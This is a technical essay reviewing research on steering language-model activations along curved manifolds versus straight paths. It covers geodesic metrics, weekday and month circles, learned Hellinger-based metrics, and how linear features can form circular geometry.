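Wurgaft and colleagues describe each way of steering as following a geodesic, with a different metric for each. For a small step δ from an activation h, the metrics give these lengths:

- **Flat:** ‖δ‖
- **Density:** ‖δ‖ / √(α·ρ(h) + β), where ρ(h) is high where real activations are common, and α and β are positive constants
- **Pullback:** √(‖Jδ‖² + ε‖δ‖²), where Jδ is the change in the output, measured in square roots of probabilities, and ε is a small constant

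Under the flat metric, the geodesic from Monday to Thursday is the chord, which is 1.95 radii long, while the arc is 2.69 radii long. If the density is high everywhere on the circle and low everywhere else, the arc is the shorter path only if a step off the circle counts for more than 1.38 times as much as a step along it. The constants α and β set this ratio, so the analyst's choice of them helps decide which path is a geodesic.

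Real activations for weekdays may not fill the circle either, because no question has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the activations form seven tight clusters, the gaps between neighbouring days are as empty as the middle of the circle. The path from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday crosses three of these gaps, a total of 2.60 radii, so the density metric could favour the chord. Wurgaft and colleagues followed the spline in their experiments and offer the density metric as a theoretical account of it.

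The pullback metric has a similar problem. It resembles the metric of geodesic IG, but measures change in a whole set of probabilities instead of a single score. If two outputs each put all their probability on a different day, they are 90° apart on the sphere of square roots. The shortest path from Monday to Thursday mixes the two directly, with half the probability on each at the midpoint, while the path through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long. So for confident answers, the shortest path in output space is the jump that Wurgaft and colleagues regard as unnatural.

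They exclude this path by requiring outputs to follow the fitted output curve. They also studied a network that predicts video of a car in a valley. The activation path found from outputs left the activation curve when they dropped the requirement there. With the requirement, the path stayed close to the curve, at an average distance of 0.29, compared with 2.22 for a straight line.

However, the video experiment is weaker evidence for a link between activations and behaviour. Its "output" is a set of probabilities for the car's position, calculated from the distances between the current activation and points on the activation curve, so the output curve is related to the activation curve by definition. The decoded pictures are more convincing, since the car looks blurred at intermediate points on the straight path but moves smoothly when the path follows the curve.

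For the language model, the search for activations from outputs started on the straight line and ended closer to the curve, which is evidence of a relationship. But the search covered only 32 of the 64 directions, and R² counts only deviations in the directions in which the curve extends, so a path could match well by this measure and still deviate from the curve in other directions. When the concept was age, the match was poor even by this measure.

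### What counts as natural

An output counts as natural under the deviation score if it is close to one fitted curve. A model given "The meeting is on either Monday or Thursday" might reasonably assign each day half the probability. That output would score badly even though no one had altered the model's activations.

Wurgaft and colleagues themselves found that natural states do not all lie on a single curve. They asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, for days up to 20 days ahead, which made it less certain. When they grouped the activations by the size of the number as well as by answer, the activations for each number size formed their own circle, and the circles together formed something like a curved cylinder. Averaging only by answer merges these circles into one and discards the differences in certainty.

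In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied uncertainty more directly by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they fixed the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve.

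They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. At the halfway point, the goal was a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100. Adding half the difference between the two average activations produced the right mean but a much wider distribution. Following a spline through the intermediate averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

The straight path could have produced the intended result, a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Averaging the probabilities of the two original distributions would give a standard deviation of 224, but the straight path averages last-layer activations, which roughly averages the logits. If the two distributions were exactly normal and equally wide, averaging their logits would give the intended distribution. The straight path's extra width suggests that the model's logits depart from the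 normal shape, probably for numbers far from the mean, which are rare in the lists.

A second experiment makes it harder to call the wide distribution unnatural. The mean of the numbers in the list switched abruptly from 300 to 700, with no intervention on the activations. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wide prediction is reasonable while the evidence is mixed. Sarfati and colleagues' results show that a model can pass through a high-variance state on its own, though they don't establish that the activations on the straight path match those after the switch. The curved path represents a gradual change in the mean and suits an analyst who wants to change only the mean.

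### How much the labels supply

Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of the weekdays and months from the activations. They averaged the activations for each label, then ordered the averages by their angle in the two directions with the most variation. They also decided that the curve should close. The objection that they built the order into the curve does apply to letters and ages, for which they numbered the averages in the correct order before fitting the spline.

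The labels still make the distance correlations less impressive, because fitting both curves in the same order can produce a high correlation along the curves and a low one for straight lines. If every letter were equally far from every other letter in both activation space and output space, neither space would contain any alphabetical order. But if a curve were fitted through the letters from C to Z in each space, distances along both curves would grow with the number of letters passed, so they would correlate almost perfectly. Straight-line distances would carry no information about the order.

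For months, the correlation also depends on how distance around the loop is measured. If the twelve months were evenly spaced on a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate at 0.97 with distances along the circle taken the shorter way round, but only at 0.55 with distances that never cross from December to January. The published description of the calculation doesn't specify which distance was used, so the low correlation of 0.53 may not reflect unusual curvature.

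The steering results are less vulnerable to this problem, because the model's outputs could have gone wrong anywhere between the averages. But the curved path passes through the average activation for each intermediate day, where a natural output is likely. A fairer comparison would use a path of three straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On a flat circle, this path would always stay at least 90% of the radius from the centre. If it worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the averages for the intermediate days rather than from the curve between them.

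Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama's word probabilities change smoothly during interpolation between the averages for neighbouring days, such as Wednesday and Thursday, which makes the three-segment path a serious alternative.

An experiment with arbitrary words makes it less likely that the result depends on familiar sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 25 words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it. The model learned from the prompt which words were neighbours. Moving along one axis of a surface fitted to the activations changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other axis did the reverse. Along straight paths, the predictions again jumped between distant positions. However, the researchers supplied the grid coordinates when they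 fitted the surface.

### A metric without labelled answers

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove most of this supervision. They train an encoder network to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. A step's length is then roughly how far it moves the code. An optimizer starts with 50 points on a straight line and adjusts them to make the path shorter by this measure.

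The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven day names, but it doesn't need a label for each question or the order of the days. The endpoints of the test paths and the output curve used for scoring still come from labelled averages. The table compares the learned metric with straight paths and the labelled spline. The deviation scores are not directly comparable with those of Wurgaft and colleagues, because the questions and interventions differ.

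| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from natural outputs, straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Deviation, labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Deviation, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of the target, straight and spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Final probability of the target, learned metric | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

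The learned metric gives much more natural outputs than the labelled spline for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. So an analyst can find useful paths without being told the order of the days.

Much of that advantage may come from how much of the activation each method replaces, rather than from the path. The learned method replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the straight path and the spline replace only 64 directions and keep the rest from the original question. Those two barely steer the model, and the target day has a probability of only about 5% at the end of a weekday path. When Oozeer and colleagues confined encoders to the same 64 directions, the encoders did no better than the straight path, whichever distances they had learned.

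When the straight path and the spline follow the same replacement rule, they perform almost the same on weekdays, and the straight path does slightly better on months and ages. This is weak evidence against the spline, since neither path reaches the target reliably. A method can also get a good naturalness score without steering if it leaves the output close to where it started.

Oozeer and colleagues also computed the pullback metric for weekdays directly from the model, without the encoder. These paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between endpoints, and every reported score was the same for both methods. They conclude that the encoder learned the right metric. But both optimizations started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it. Testing a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would distinguish between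 these explanations. They leave that test to future work, and without it, their results can't show that a curved path is necessary.

### How straight directions can form a circle

A curve in activation space can be compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters since the last break. A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

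Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, each with its own direction and active over a range of counts. Interpolating between the two or three active at a time closely reproduces the same curve, so an analyst can describe the model as using ten overlapping features or one continuous quantity.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain how a set of ordinary linear features can produce a circle. They trained an autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. Each word i has a fixed direction wᵢ, and the compressed activation is the sum of the directions of the words present. With fᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

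ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² · fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) · fⱼ + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a constant and the sum is the interference from other words. Earlier accounts treated interference as noise to be kept small. If two words often occur together, however, each is evidence for the other, and overlapping directions improve the reconstruction. "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

January occurs more often with February and December than with August, so a compressed code places neighbouring months in similar directions. These directions form a circle, although each activation is still a sum of fixed directions. A decoder without the ReLU reconstructed the months with an R² of 0.98. As the code gets larger, the months' directions become perpendicular and the circle disappears. In a smaller simulation with 12 cyclically correlated features, a circle appeared when the code had fewer than six dimensions.

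On this account, a point inside the circle can represent a mixture of months. A passage that mentions both January and July has an activation that includes the sum of their directions, and half of that sum is the midpoint of the straight path between them. Such a mixture is ordinary for a model that records which words are present, but it may not be for a model that has to give one month as an answer.

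Prieto and colleagues distinguish this from a circle that a network needs for calculation. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 5 plus 4 can equal 2, form circles even when all pairs of numbers occur together equally often. The networks encode the sine and cosine of an angle, each along its own direction. Accuracy was 94% with only those directions and 3% without them. Adding four days to Monday is the same kind of arithmetic, so the weekday circle could come from word statistics, calculation, or both. The autoencoder result shows that word statistics are enough to produce such a circle, but not that they produced the one in Llama.

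Bhalla and colleagues propose a model that covers both straight and curved concepts, in which an activation is a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. If every curve is a straight ray from zero, this reduces to the usual sum of feature directions. They caution that calling these structures "manifolds" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since no one has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

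### From steering to attribution

The curved path doesn't necessarily give better attributions, even if it is better for steering. On the flat circle with radius 1, let a be the position along the direction from Monday to Thursday and b the position at right angles to it, both measured from the centre. From Monday to Thursday, a rises from −0.97 to 0.97, while b is 0.22 at both ends. The output F = a·b therefore changes by 0.43 in total.

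On the chord, b never changes, so a gets an attribution of 0.43 and b gets 0. On the arc, b rises to 1 and falls back, and the attributions are 1.56 for a and −1.13 for b, which still sum to 0.43. Each attribution differs between the two paths by 1.13 in size, which equals the area between the chord and the arc, by Green's theorem for a product.

Someone who wants to know which coordinates distinguish the Monday state from the Thursday state would probably prefer the answer from the chord, because b is the same in both states. The arc is necessary for following the output as the activation passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. A naturalness score can't be used to choose between these questions. Wurgaft and colleagues did not compute attributions.

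Unnatural states can also help show how a model works. Gurnee and colleagues set the six-dimensional character-count subspace to zero in one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. The result is good evidence that the model uses this subspace to decide where lines end, whether or not the altered activation resembles a normal one.
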